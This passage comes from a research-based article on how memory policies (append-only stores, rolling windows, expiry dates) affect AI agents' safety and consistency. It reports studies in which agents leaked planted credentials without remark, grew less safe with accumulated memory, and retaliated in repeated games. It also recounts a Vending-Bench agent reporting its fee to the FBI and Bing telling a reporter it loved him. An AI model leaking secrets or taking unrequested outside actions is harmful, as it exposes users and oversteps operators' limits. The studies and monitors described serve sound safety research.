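The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, also produced many false positives. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and agreed with 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, but found none that it had missed. At the registrar, only 29% of the violations it flagged were real, so a measured rate of 0.4 there could correspond to a true rate of about 0.12.

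The researchers argue that these mistakes raise every point on the curve equally, so they can't produce a trend. Their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers (5%) from the agent without memory, but 112 of 678 (17%) from agents with memory. If memories make false alarms more common, adding more might increase them further. The Enron results are less affected, because the judge wrongly flagged only two safe answers from agents with memory there. They are probably the best evidence for the trend, although the effect is smaller.

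### Agents that keep notes in files

A second experiment tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work on a user's computer, with access to files and the command line, and keep their memory in plain text files. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings as passwords and other credentials. They needed no judge, because they counted a violation whenever one of those strings appeared in the agent's answer, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls.

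The researchers used 20 ordinary developer tasks. In one, the agent had written itself a note on how to run a health check, and following that note would expose credentials. They varied only the amount of unrelated developer work surrounding the note in memory, using 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens.

Violations increased with memory length in all seven tested combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at a violation rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference of four tasks out of 20. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

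The extra records contained no secret for the agent to leak, so the amount of text seems to matter more here than it did for the office assistants. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less influence in a longer prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) supports this indirectly. It reports that five models did 13.9% to 85% worse on mathematics, coding and question answering as the input grew, even when they could find all the relevant information.

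They also suggest that months of routine talk about settings and services make handling credentials seem normal. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that experience from harmless tasks alone made agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to records of the agent carrying out tasks, which reinforce its tendency to act when it should refuse. That would be another case of a model imitating its stored examples. To tell the two explanations apart, the file experiment would have needed filler text unrelated to software.

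### Catching a bad record before the agent answers

Memory can cause a violation only if the model sees an unsafe record, so software can look for one before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor lists the people and attributes in the new message and in each retrieved record, then checks where they match and where the contexts conflict. It uses these comparisons, along with each record's age and similarity score, to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. The harness can then remove the suspicious records, have the model answer without memory, or send the case for checking.

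The monitor caught 97.0% of violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar, but many of its alarms were false. The reported F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.692 and 0.573. These imply that only about 54% and 40% of alarms were correct. The monitor still had higher F1 scores than rival monitors built on American privacy rules for health and education.

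Those figures measure agreement with the judge, and about half of the judge's flags were wrong. They also measure only prediction. An expense agent that ignored its memory after every alarm would probably avoid many bad answers, but it would also ignore useful records whenever the alarm was false.

### When the right answer reverses

Keeping everything is most obviously risky when a fact changes and the old version stays in the store. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case. An agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 similar-looking tasks. After two phases of 40 tasks, the accepted tool changed without warning. A final phase followed the reversal. The researchers ran the sequence 50 times for each memory policy.

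Append-only memory worked well in the earlier phases because the stored answer was still correct. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded during the reversal. Its second column comes from a version in which the agent's choices ran real tools on real data files.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Newest successful record replaces the old one | 0.210 | 0.203 |
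| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the agent kept following an old record to a tool that no longer worked. Replacing old records with new ones didn't fix this, because that policy saved a tool only after it had succeeded. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool rarely has a new success to save, so the old record can remain in place.

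TEPA avoids this by counting failures against a record. It gives each record a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value, which is what the record claims. For the expense agent, the key might be "hotel limit" and the value "$180". With s observations in favour of a record and f against it, the estimate that it is still valid is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this test alone, a record with 40 successes would need 95 failures before it was retired, so a second test retires a record once fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes are successes. TEPA's score of 0.950 means about two failures in 40 tasks, and most of its errors came just after the switch. Without the retirement step, its success rate fell to 0.211, about the same as with append-only memory.

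The store can still keep everything, because retired records move from the view to an archive, where people can inspect them and the agent can restore them if the old rule returns. Retiring records slightly lowers performance when nothing has changed. TEPA led append-only memory by 74 points during the reversal but by only 16.7 points over all four equally long phases, so append-only memory was about two points ahead on average in the other three.

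A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in these tests. The tests show what happens when an agent trusts its memory, but they don't estimate how often a real model would do so. Zhou and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the newest one also scored 89.0%, because in this test the agent received each new fact directly and didn't have to discover it through failure.

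The advantage disappeared in harder cases. When questions required the model to connect several facts, TEPA got 4% right, compared with 8% for append-only memory. With a much longer history, TEPA got none right, compared with 35% for append-only memory. These tests used only 20 to 100 questions, but they suggest that retiring records can do more harm than good. TEPA also depends on recognising that two records concern the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys in the tool test, its success rate during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777.

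Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory becomes worse than none:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that an outdated record reaches the prompt, η is the chance that the model then follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. Suppose an old hotel limit is in the prompt for 60% of hotel claims and the expense agent follows it half the time. The outdated limit then causes errors on 30% of those claims, so memory helps the agent only if its other records prevent errors on more than 30%.

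### Why old and new records make results unstable

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested how real models handle updated facts in customer support, IT operations and personal assistant tasks. In one customer support task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in a later one. The agent then has to pay the refund in another session. Only the newest amount is correct, and the agent can find it only in memory.

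One memory policy kept past sessions and retrieved the most similar ones by their embeddings. The table shows its success rates on updated facts.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| IT operations | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Personal assistant | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The gpt-4.1-mini figures are averages of three runs with different random seeds. In customer support, those runs scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75, so a single run could have made the same system look poor or excellent.

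Similarity search makes this kind of conflict likely. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The paper reports that contradictory statements are on average more similar to each other than two phrasings of the same fact, because changing one number alters less of the text than rewording a sentence does. A search for the port therefore returns both numbers, and the similarity scores don't show which is current.

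The model then has to choose between them, and small details of wording or position may determine the choice. If the same detail affected every task in a run, the errors would also cluster in that run. Judging by the rates, each run probably had 20 test tasks. If each task had an independent 70% chance of success, the best and worst of three runs would differ by about 17 points on average, much less than the gap of 45 points.

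In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that errors clustered in this way. They gave 39 models lists that repeatedly updated the values of 46 categories, such as musical instruments, then asked for each category's latest value. When each category had at least 200 values, accuracy tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the list. The temperature was 0, so sampling didn't cause the difference. They suggest that a model's attention settles on either early or recent entries, but they didn't inspect attention to check.

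More than half of the wrong answers were earlier values from the right category, as if an expense agent had applied an old hotel limit. All 39 models were better at recalling the first value than the latest one. But the size of the problem varied greatly. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 for the latest values and o1 scored 22. An expense agent is also unlikely to have 200 versions of one limit, and with three values per category, the models still averaged about 94%.

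The 45-point gap was the largest of nine such gaps for retrieval. The nine averaged 16 points, compared with 11 to 12 for policies that overwrite old facts. Each seed also generates its own tasks, so the three runs weren't exact repeats, and some sets of tasks may have been harder than others.

### Is the cause the store, the view or the model?

A larger store matters only if it changes which records the harness retrieves or makes the prompt longer, because the model reads only the view. Short-Term Memory limited both the store and the view, so its low violation rates can't show that deleting old records was necessary.

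A larger store can also help. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that an agent whose memory bank kept growing over a stream of tasks gradually overtook an agent without memory. The stream included web tasks, where a past solution may stay useful longer than a hotel limit does.

In Mishra and Mishra's first round of tests on updated facts, gpt-4.1-mini with retrieval succeeded on 30 of 60 tasks. The correct value was in the prompt for 55 of the 60, so in about 25 of the 30 failures, the harness had found the right record but the model didn't use it. A human check suggests this count is slightly too high, because the automatic test sometimes missed correct values that the agent had reformatted.

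Better use of the same records can remove the failure. When Mishra and Mishra put all past sessions in the prompt in chronological order, all three models in the table scored 1.00 on updated facts. The prompt still contained the outdated values, but the order showed which value was the latest. However, these histories covered only a few sessions and stated each change plainly. Fan and colleagues chose questions that a weaker model usually got wrong, and found that a model with the full history still often gave outdated answers.

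Newer models don't all respond the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00 on the customer support tasks with the full history but 0.75 with retrieval. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.75 even with the full history, because it sometimes quoted the right refund and then asked for a supervisor's approval. The benchmark counted this as a failure, though a company might prefer that the agent ask.

Other researchers locate the problem in retrieval. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. Average accuracy varied by 20 points between retrieval methods, but by only 3 to 8 points between writing methods. GPT-5-mini failed to use a relevant record on only 4% to 8% of questions. *WhenLoss* (2026), by contrast, found that most of the six memory systems it examined lost more information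 when writing than when retrieving.

This disagreement is partly about definitions, since Yuan and colleagues count a detail that was never stored properly as a retrieval failure. They also took their questions from a general test of long conversations, whereas Mishra and Mishra deliberately gave their agents facts that changed. A model may use a relevant record reliably when there is only one version of it, but much less reliably when an older version is also present. That would explain why a model can seem to use memory well in one test and poorly in another.

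For changed facts, the main cause of failure seems to be a view that mixes old and new versions, together with a model that can't reliably tell which one applies. Zhu, Ro and colleagues' simple retrieval system failed when similar passages crowded the right one out of the prompt. In the file experiment, the length or tone of the surrounding text caused the harm. Checking retrieval alone could miss some of these differences. *StaleBench*, a benchmark from November 2026, reports that a retrieval score ranked memory policies wrongly, so it also measures the model's answers.

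Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared memory systems on the simulated emails and chats of six users. After three weeks, a memory with a size limit answered 94.2% of questions correctly, more than a system that kept everything with a note of its source. By nine weeks, the order had reversed. The limited memory's accuracy on early facts had fallen from 96% to 72% because it had removed them, while the other system had risen to 90%. The unlimited system's accuracy also depended on how it displayed old facts. On one set of 81 questions, it gave 72 correct answers when old and new versions appeared as separate dated entries, and 79 when the history was written as ordinary prose. Spencer attributes the difference to outdated values reappearing in what the model was shown. A third system kept an unlimited store but showed the model a small, edited selection from it. It was the best memory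 system at both three and nine weeks, scoring 96.8% at three.

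## Does a rolling window make behaviour steadier?

A rolling window limits how long an early mistake can stay in an agent's memory. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the agent that kept only recent records had a roughly constant rate of safety violations. But in the copying model, a short window makes an agent swing more between lenient and strict, because a few unusual decisions can fill the window.

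Results from experiments with real models are mixed. In games between agents, longer windows often turn cooperation into lasting conflict, but in a traffic simulation, agents with the full history behaved more consistently from run to run. The effect seems to depend largely on what the older records contain. A window can also remove an instruction the agent still needs.

### Longer memory can end cooperation

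In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against each other for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player gains in a single round by defecting, but all players do better if everyone cooperates. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round with the same opponents, so the agents had a reason to protect each other's trust. The researchers varied how many past rounds an agent saw, from 0 to 80, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They tested seven open-weight models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

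When the window increased from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows average cooperation in per cent and the standard deviation between the three runs for five combinations.

| Model and game | Window 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1 ± 1.8 | 36.2 ± 11.4 | 23.4 ± 2.2 | 16.7 ± 5.2 | 12.3 ± 2.3 | 20.6 ± 15.1 |
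| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods Game | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 63.1 ± 3.3 | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 57.1 ± 6.0 | 45.8 ± 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Traveler's Dilemma | 92.8 ± 7.7 | 78.4 ± 14.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 66.6 ± 42.9 | 34.2 ± 46.6 | 12.6 ± 15.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Trust Game | 45.0 ± 1.0 | 24.9 ± 5.4 | 21.3 ± 3.4 | 10.2 ± 3.7 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 2.2 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 98.0 ± 1.8 | 92.0 ± 3.9 | 90.2 ± 7.6 | 99.2 ± 0.3 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 98.3 ± 0.7 |

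Lengthening the window can reduce cooperation even when the window is still short. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 84.9% of cases with a window of three rounds, but in only 36.2% with a window of five. With no memory (a window of 0), every model cooperated in fewer than 15% of cases in the Trust Game, probably because an agent that can't see past rounds can't reward a partner for cooperating. Cooperation was usually highest with a window of one to five rounds.

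Suppose two agents are cooperating and one of them defects by chance in round 10. With a window of two, the defection is out of view from round 13 onwards, and if both agents cooperate in the meantime, the prompt then shows only cooperation. With a window of 80, the defection stays in view until round 90, and any retaliation stays in view for just as many rounds. Each retaliation gives the other agent a new reason to defect, so the prompt can fill with defections.

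Liu and colleagues also paired agents that had different windows. In the Trust Game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw 80 rounds had a cooperation rate 28 points lower than that of its partner, which saw two. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short window played the Public Goods Game with two long-memory agents, its cooperation rate was 33 points higher than theirs.

### Length, content and reasoning

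A longer window puts more text in the prompt, which can affect a model regardless of the text's content. To separate length from content, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced all but the two most recent rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and the recovery shrank as they left more real rounds in the window. The number of rounds stayed the same, so prompt length can't explain the difference.

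The invented records hid old defections but also gave the model 78 examples of cooperation to copy, so the test can't show that deleting the old rounds would have worked as well. The results for genuine two-round windows suggest that deletion often helps, but less than the invented records did. With a two-round window, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in only 45% of cases in the Trust Game.

Whether agents write out their reasoning also matters. They normally did so before choosing, but Liu and colleagues repeated the games with agents that gave only their choice. In the Trust Game with a window of 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning but in only 6.9% of cases with it. The researchers suggest that agents who write out their reasoning spend more words listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

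That example is the paper's largest difference for this model, and there are exceptions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average reward is 200 if everyone always cooperates and 100 if nobody does. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's reward fell from 195 to 117 as the window grew from 2 to 80, almost the same fall as with reasoning. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B hardly cooperated without reasoning at most window lengths, but with reasoning and a window of 80 it cooperated about half the time.

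With longer windows, the agents also used fewer words about trust and cooperation in their reasoning, while their use of words about risk and betrayal stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With a window of 80, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Its cooperation also rose in the three games outside the training data, including from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game.

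The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. Even after fine-tuning, 12% to 25% of runs in the Traveler's Dilemma collapsed into defection at some window lengths.

### Do runs also become less alike?

Liu and colleagues report that longer windows make the outcome depend more on chance events early in a run. For Llama-4-Scout in the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation between runs grew from 0.2 points with a window of 2 to 24.0 with a window of 80. They attribute this to retaliation, which one run may fall into after an early defection while another avoids it.

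However, their full results don't show a general increase in spread. Cooperation fell in 18 combinations. The spread was larger at 80 than at 2 in ten of these, and smaller in the other eight. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, runs often differed most at intermediate window lengths. With a window of 40, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Those figures are possible only if the model cooperated most of the time in one run and hardly ever in the other two. With a window of 80, it probably cooperated much less than half the time in all three, so the runs differed less.

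This looks like the copying model with two stable habits, where chance decides which one a run adopts. Agreement between runs is also a poor measure of success, because Llama-4-Scout's runs in the Trust Game were most alike with windows of 40 and 80, where the agents almost always defected.

### The settings that stayed cooperative

In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed high from a window of 2 up to 80. Five were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation declined only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. The other five were Llama-3.3-70B in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Public Goods Game and the Trust Game, and Llama-4-Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma. Liu and colleagues describe all ten as having at least 95% cooperation throughout, but Qwen's cooperation fell to 90.2% in the Trust Game with a window of 10.

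Some of these agents may never have had a history that made cooperation difficult. Four of the five models that stayed cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 100.0% cooperation at every window length above 0, so their longer windows contained more cooperative rounds and almost no defections. A stronger test would insert a few defections and measure how long each agent took to return to cooperating.

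Qwen's results in the Trust Game are better evidence of resilience, because its agents sometimes defected and cooperation was still about 98% with a window of 80. Some cooperative models also mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and cooperated anyway. No model was cooperative in every game at every window length. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, was almost perfectly cooperative in three games, but its cooperation fell from 50.8% to 6.9% in the fourth. A company therefore can't assume that a model which handles a long history well in one task will do so in another.

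### A population that remembers defections

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found a similar effect with much shorter memories. They placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a simulated two-dimensional space, where each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. Each agent's prompt included up to three past interactions with each neighbour. In the main experiment, every agent also had personality scores, so some were more agreeable or anxious than others.

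The table shows the share of agents that cooperated and how much that share fluctuated within a run, measured by its standard deviation over time. The figures are averages over ten runs with personalities and three without.

| Past interactions shown | Cooperation, with personalities | Fluctuation | Cooperation, without personalities | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.045 | 0.962 | 0.029 |
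| 1 | 0.260 | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.750 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.509 | 0.096 |

When agents had personalities, the population was about equally steady whether they remembered no interactions or three. But most agents kept cooperating in large groups when they had no memory, and scattered and kept defecting when they remembered three interactions. When they remembered one, groups of cooperators repeatedly formed and broke up. When agents had no personalities, cooperation declined more slowly and the fluctuations kept growing.

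Agents without memory cooperated in Hishiki and colleagues' study, but most of those in Liu and colleagues' study did not. One likely reason is that Hishiki and colleagues' prompt always showed what each neighbour was currently doing. An agent with no stored history could therefore still tell a cooperator from a defector, much as an agent with a one-round window could in Liu and colleagues' study.

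Their window also differs because it stores a limited number of interactions per opponent and keeps them after the opponent moves away. If two agents meet again 200 steps later, each still sees how the other behaved last time. Similarly, an expense agent that kept each employee's last three claims would soon drop a frequent traveller's old claims, but could keep an infrequent traveller's bad claim for years.

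The simulation guaranteed that there would be defections to remember, because about half the agents started by defecting and the software flipped each agent's choice with 3% probability at every step. This may explain why even a very short memory did so much damage.

Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three interactions. It fell similarly in the first 30 steps, which the researchers take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer histories more negatively. But there were many early defections, so the agents may simply have been describing what had happened. The finding also comes from only one model, because the researchers withdrew their results for a small Gemma model until they can validate them.

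### Agreeing on a convention

Old records can also slow agents down when the agents have no reason to distrust each other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested this in a naming game, where 16 agents tried to agree on an arbitrary letter. Each agent could play with only three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and saw their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They ran 432 simulations of 1,600 rounds, so each agent played about 200 times in each simulation.

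The study compared well-mixed networks, where a short chain of neighbours connects any two agents, with more centralised ones, where agents mostly meet within local groups. The table shows the share of matching choices in the last 50 rounds.

| Network | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 0.996 | 0.915 | 0.852 |
| Centralised | 0.942 | 0.906 | 0.891 |

The shortest window worked best in both. Of the simple rules the researchers compared, picking the letter that partners had used most often within the window best described the agents' choices. Suppose an agent's last ten partners chose M seven times and then P three times. With a window of 2, the agent sees only P and switches, but with a window of 10 it still sees mostly M.

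Longer windows also left more competing letters in use at the end. Agents that connected separate groups had the most trouble, because they received different letters from each group and a long window kept the conflicting letters in memory.

A longer window made behaviour settle later in the well-mixed networks and sooner in the centralised ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted the rounds until the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level. Lengthening the window from 2 to 10 raised this count from 419 to 615 in the well-mixed networks but cut it from 926 to 190 in the centralised ones. In the centralised networks, agents with long memories quickly settled on the letter their own group used, and different groups kept different letters. An observer who measured only change over time would call those agents steadier, although the population had failed to agree on a letter.

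The choices don't seem specific to Gemini. When the researchers showed 240 of the same histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did in 94.2%. They didn't rerun whole simulations with those models, so small differences in choices could still add up to different outcomes.

### When the full history is steadier

By contrast, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* found that bounded memory produced more outlying runs than the full dialogue history in a traffic simulation. The agents, each representing an income group, chose between public transport, driving and park-and-ride over 30 simulated days. Bounded memory cut average token use by 56%, from 448,200 a day to 197,200. It also lowered the low-income group's average share of trips by public transport from about 56% to 47%.

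A run with bounded memory used fewer tokens but took about 28% longer, although varying server load may have affected the timing. A company that pays per token would save money on each run, but it might need more runs to get an equally reliable average.

The researchers' explanation is that the full history gave the agents a steadier basis for comparison. This is plausible because fares, routes and income stayed the same throughout, so a journey on day 3 was still useful evidence on day 25. The agents also had no opponent to punish, whereas in Liu and colleagues' games an old defection could keep a conflict going long after the other player was willing to cooperate.

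The evidence for the extra variation is weaker here than in the games. It comes from plots of ten runs for each version, and the researchers don't quantify the spread. Their software also made adjustments smaller as the simulation went on, so by day 30 one decision could change an agent's mix of travel choices by only about 3%. This made the agents steadier than most, whatever they remembered. An agent that could change its mind completely every day might respond quite differently to bounded memory.

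### Did a full window cause the breakdowns?

Games and simulated commutes have few rules to keep track of. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents the longer and more varied job of running a simulated vending machine business. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock, set prices and refill the machine over up to 2,000 messages. Its prompt contained the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save unlimited notes, so only the history in its prompt was limited.

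GPT-4o mini ran five times with each of three window sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens) and did worst with the largest. This fits the game results, but it is weak evidence. Only two of the five runs with the standard 30,000-token window ended with more money than they started with, so a single lucky run could change the ranking.

Every model tested had runs that broke down. Typically, an agent assumed an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, and misunderstood the resulting error. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed and reported the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. An o3-mini agent began typing the names of its tools instead of calling them and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. Each failed attempt went into the window, where the model could copy it, but the researchers didn't test whether copying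 caused the repetition.

Backlund and Petersson then tested whether agents broke down because their windows had filled. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the window became full. The correlation was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window filled. They concluded that growing input length couldn't by itself explain the failures.

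That conclusion is reasonable, since the prompt stops growing once the window is full and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. However, the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and would be 0.81 without it. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full window causes failure, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to fill its window later and stop selling later. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a long prompt from that of losing old information, since the loss begins only when the window is full.

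The notes could have made up for that loss, but agents with smaller windows didn't use them noticeably more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never looked it up again. (These models are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that runs for a simulated year.)

### When an instruction scrolls out of view

A rolling window discards the oldest records first, so it can remove a rule that is still in force. Suppose the expense agent's harness puts all messages into one window of 30,000 tokens, and each claim takes about 1,500 tokens. The window then holds about 20 claims, or ten days of work. On day 30, finance sends a message raising the hotel limit from $150 to $180, and the agent starts approving $170 rooms. Around day 40, the message drops out of the window. The agent may then start refusing $170 rooms again, although nobody has changed the limit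 back.

This differs from the gradual drift in the copying model because the cause disappears from the prompt in a single step. The behaviour may still change later, because the agent's recent approvals of $170 rooms remain in view and it may copy them for a while without the rule that justified them. A few chance refusals could then end the habit, and the agent would no longer have the rule it needs to correct them.

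In a busy week, the message from finance could disappear in less than a day. If the window is measured in tokens, long documents have the same effect, and an employee who attaches a 25-page hotel contract could push out most of the agent's recent history. Nothing in the remaining text would show the agent that a rule was missing.

A larger context limit doesn't necessarily prevent this. The models in Vending-Bench could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, but the harness gave them 30,000. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish how much text a model can read at once from whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. They also warn that a harness that discards intermediate results to keep the prompt short risks introducing errors.

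The usual solution is to keep standing instructions outside the window. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put the rules of the naming game in a fixed system prompt, so the window dropped only old interactions. Hishiki and colleagues' prompt also stated the rules at every step. These experiments therefore measure the effect of forgetting events, and their favourable results for short windows don't apply to a harness that also drops instructions. Losing instructions can be serious. In Fraile Navarro's work, the agent Paul usually lost its character when the harness left out its description.

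Instructions that arrive during the work are harder to protect. Someone has to recognise that the message about the $180 limit is a rule, store it outside the window, and remove it when the limit changes. A model could do this automatically, but it might miss a rule that an employee phrased casually. A summary of the old messages might also omit the rule.

When an agent seems to have forgotten an instruction, researchers can check its logs to see whether the instruction was still in the prompt. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days without paying the fee. That run lasted only about 18 simulated days, and the model's window took 51 days to fill on average. The rule may therefore still have been in the prompt, in which case a larger window would not have helped.

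### Ending the conversation early

A stricter alternative is to clear the whole history after a fixed number of messages. Microsoft did this in 2023, soon after it opened its new Bing chatbot to early users. As *Bing Unbound* recounts, the chatbot had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. The company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply.

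Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Unlike a rolling window, the reset at the session limit removed everything at once, so a strange exchange couldn't keep influencing later replies by being copied from one turn to the next. Users lost any instructions they had given, but they knew when this happened and could repeat them.

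## What does an expiry date on memories do?

A rolling window drops a record when newer ones push it out, whereas a time-to-live (TTL) policy gives each record an expiry date. Vendors mostly use expiry dates to remove outdated facts, which works reasonably well if the facts change about as fast as the developer expected. There is much less evidence that expiry dates also keep an agent's decisions steady.

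### The clock on a record

When the agent writes a record, the harness stores the time with it. A scheduled job later deletes records older than the permitted lifetime. If the job runs once a night, a record can remain for up to a day after it expires.

A cleanup job can delete expired records or just hide them from searches, and the model gets the same prompt either way. SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation* describes a memory service that hides them. Facts from conversations expire after seven days by default, and an hourly job gives each expired fact an end date. Ordinary searches then skip it, but a developer investigating a mistake can still look up what the store held on an earlier date.

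With a 30-day expiry period (TTL), the expense agent's day-30 note about the $180 hotel limit disappears on day 60, no matter how many claims arrive in between. A rolling window of 20 claims would have dropped it sooner. Because the expiry date is known in advance, the harness could message finance on day 59 to check whether the limit still applies.

If finance restores the $150 limit on day 45 without telling the agent, the agent wrongly approves $170 rooms for only 15 days. Then the note expires, leaving the agent's standing instructions, which still set the limit at $150, though the agent may keep copying its recent approvals for a while. Many memory systems couldn't recover like this. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes one in which a newer fact replaces an older one on the same topic, but in this case the agent never receives a newer fact.

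Because expiry depends only on a note's age, this note would still have expired on day 60 if finance had kept the $180 limit, and the agent would have started refusing rooms it should approve.

### When use renews a record

Some systems restart the clock whenever the agent uses a record. This protects useful records, but it also removes the upper limit on their age. If uses arrive at random, at an average rate of u per day, a record with a lifetime of L days survives on average for

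(e^(uL) − 1) / u days

With a 28-day lifetime, a record used once every four weeks lasts about 48 days, one used weekly lasts about a year, and one used twice a week lasts nearly 29 years. The agent would read its note about the $180 limit each time it handled a hotel claim, so the note would practically never expire, even after finance had restored the old limit. A lenient approval would also survive if the harness kept retrieving it.

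Renewing a memory is safer if the agent has to check it first. When GitHub (2026) announced memory for its coding assistant Copilot in January, it said that memories expire after 28 days. GitHub now says in its documentation that it deletes memories that have not been used for 28 days, and that the timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses one. Each stored fact about a codebase includes references to the code that supports it. Copilot compares these with the current code and uses the fact only if it still holds, so an outdated fact should go unused and expire.

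User preferences are harder to check, because no code shows whether a programmer still likes short comments. Copilot has to judge whether a preference is still current, so it could keep renewing one that is out of date. Users can delete preferences in their GitHub settings. Asking the agent to forget one only downvotes it, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

### How much of the store is out of date?

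If records are not renewed, the number of stale ones a TTL leaves behind is easy to estimate. Suppose a fact changes at random, once every T days on average, and never returns to its old value. A record that was true when the agent wrote it is still true at age a with probability e^(−a/T). *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026), a study of how agents should recheck their memories, notes that research on when to revisit web pages uses the same formula.

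Every record leaves the store at age L, so

share of deleted records that are still true = e^(−L/T)

If the agent writes records at a steady pace, their ages are spread evenly between 0 and L. Averaging over those ages gives

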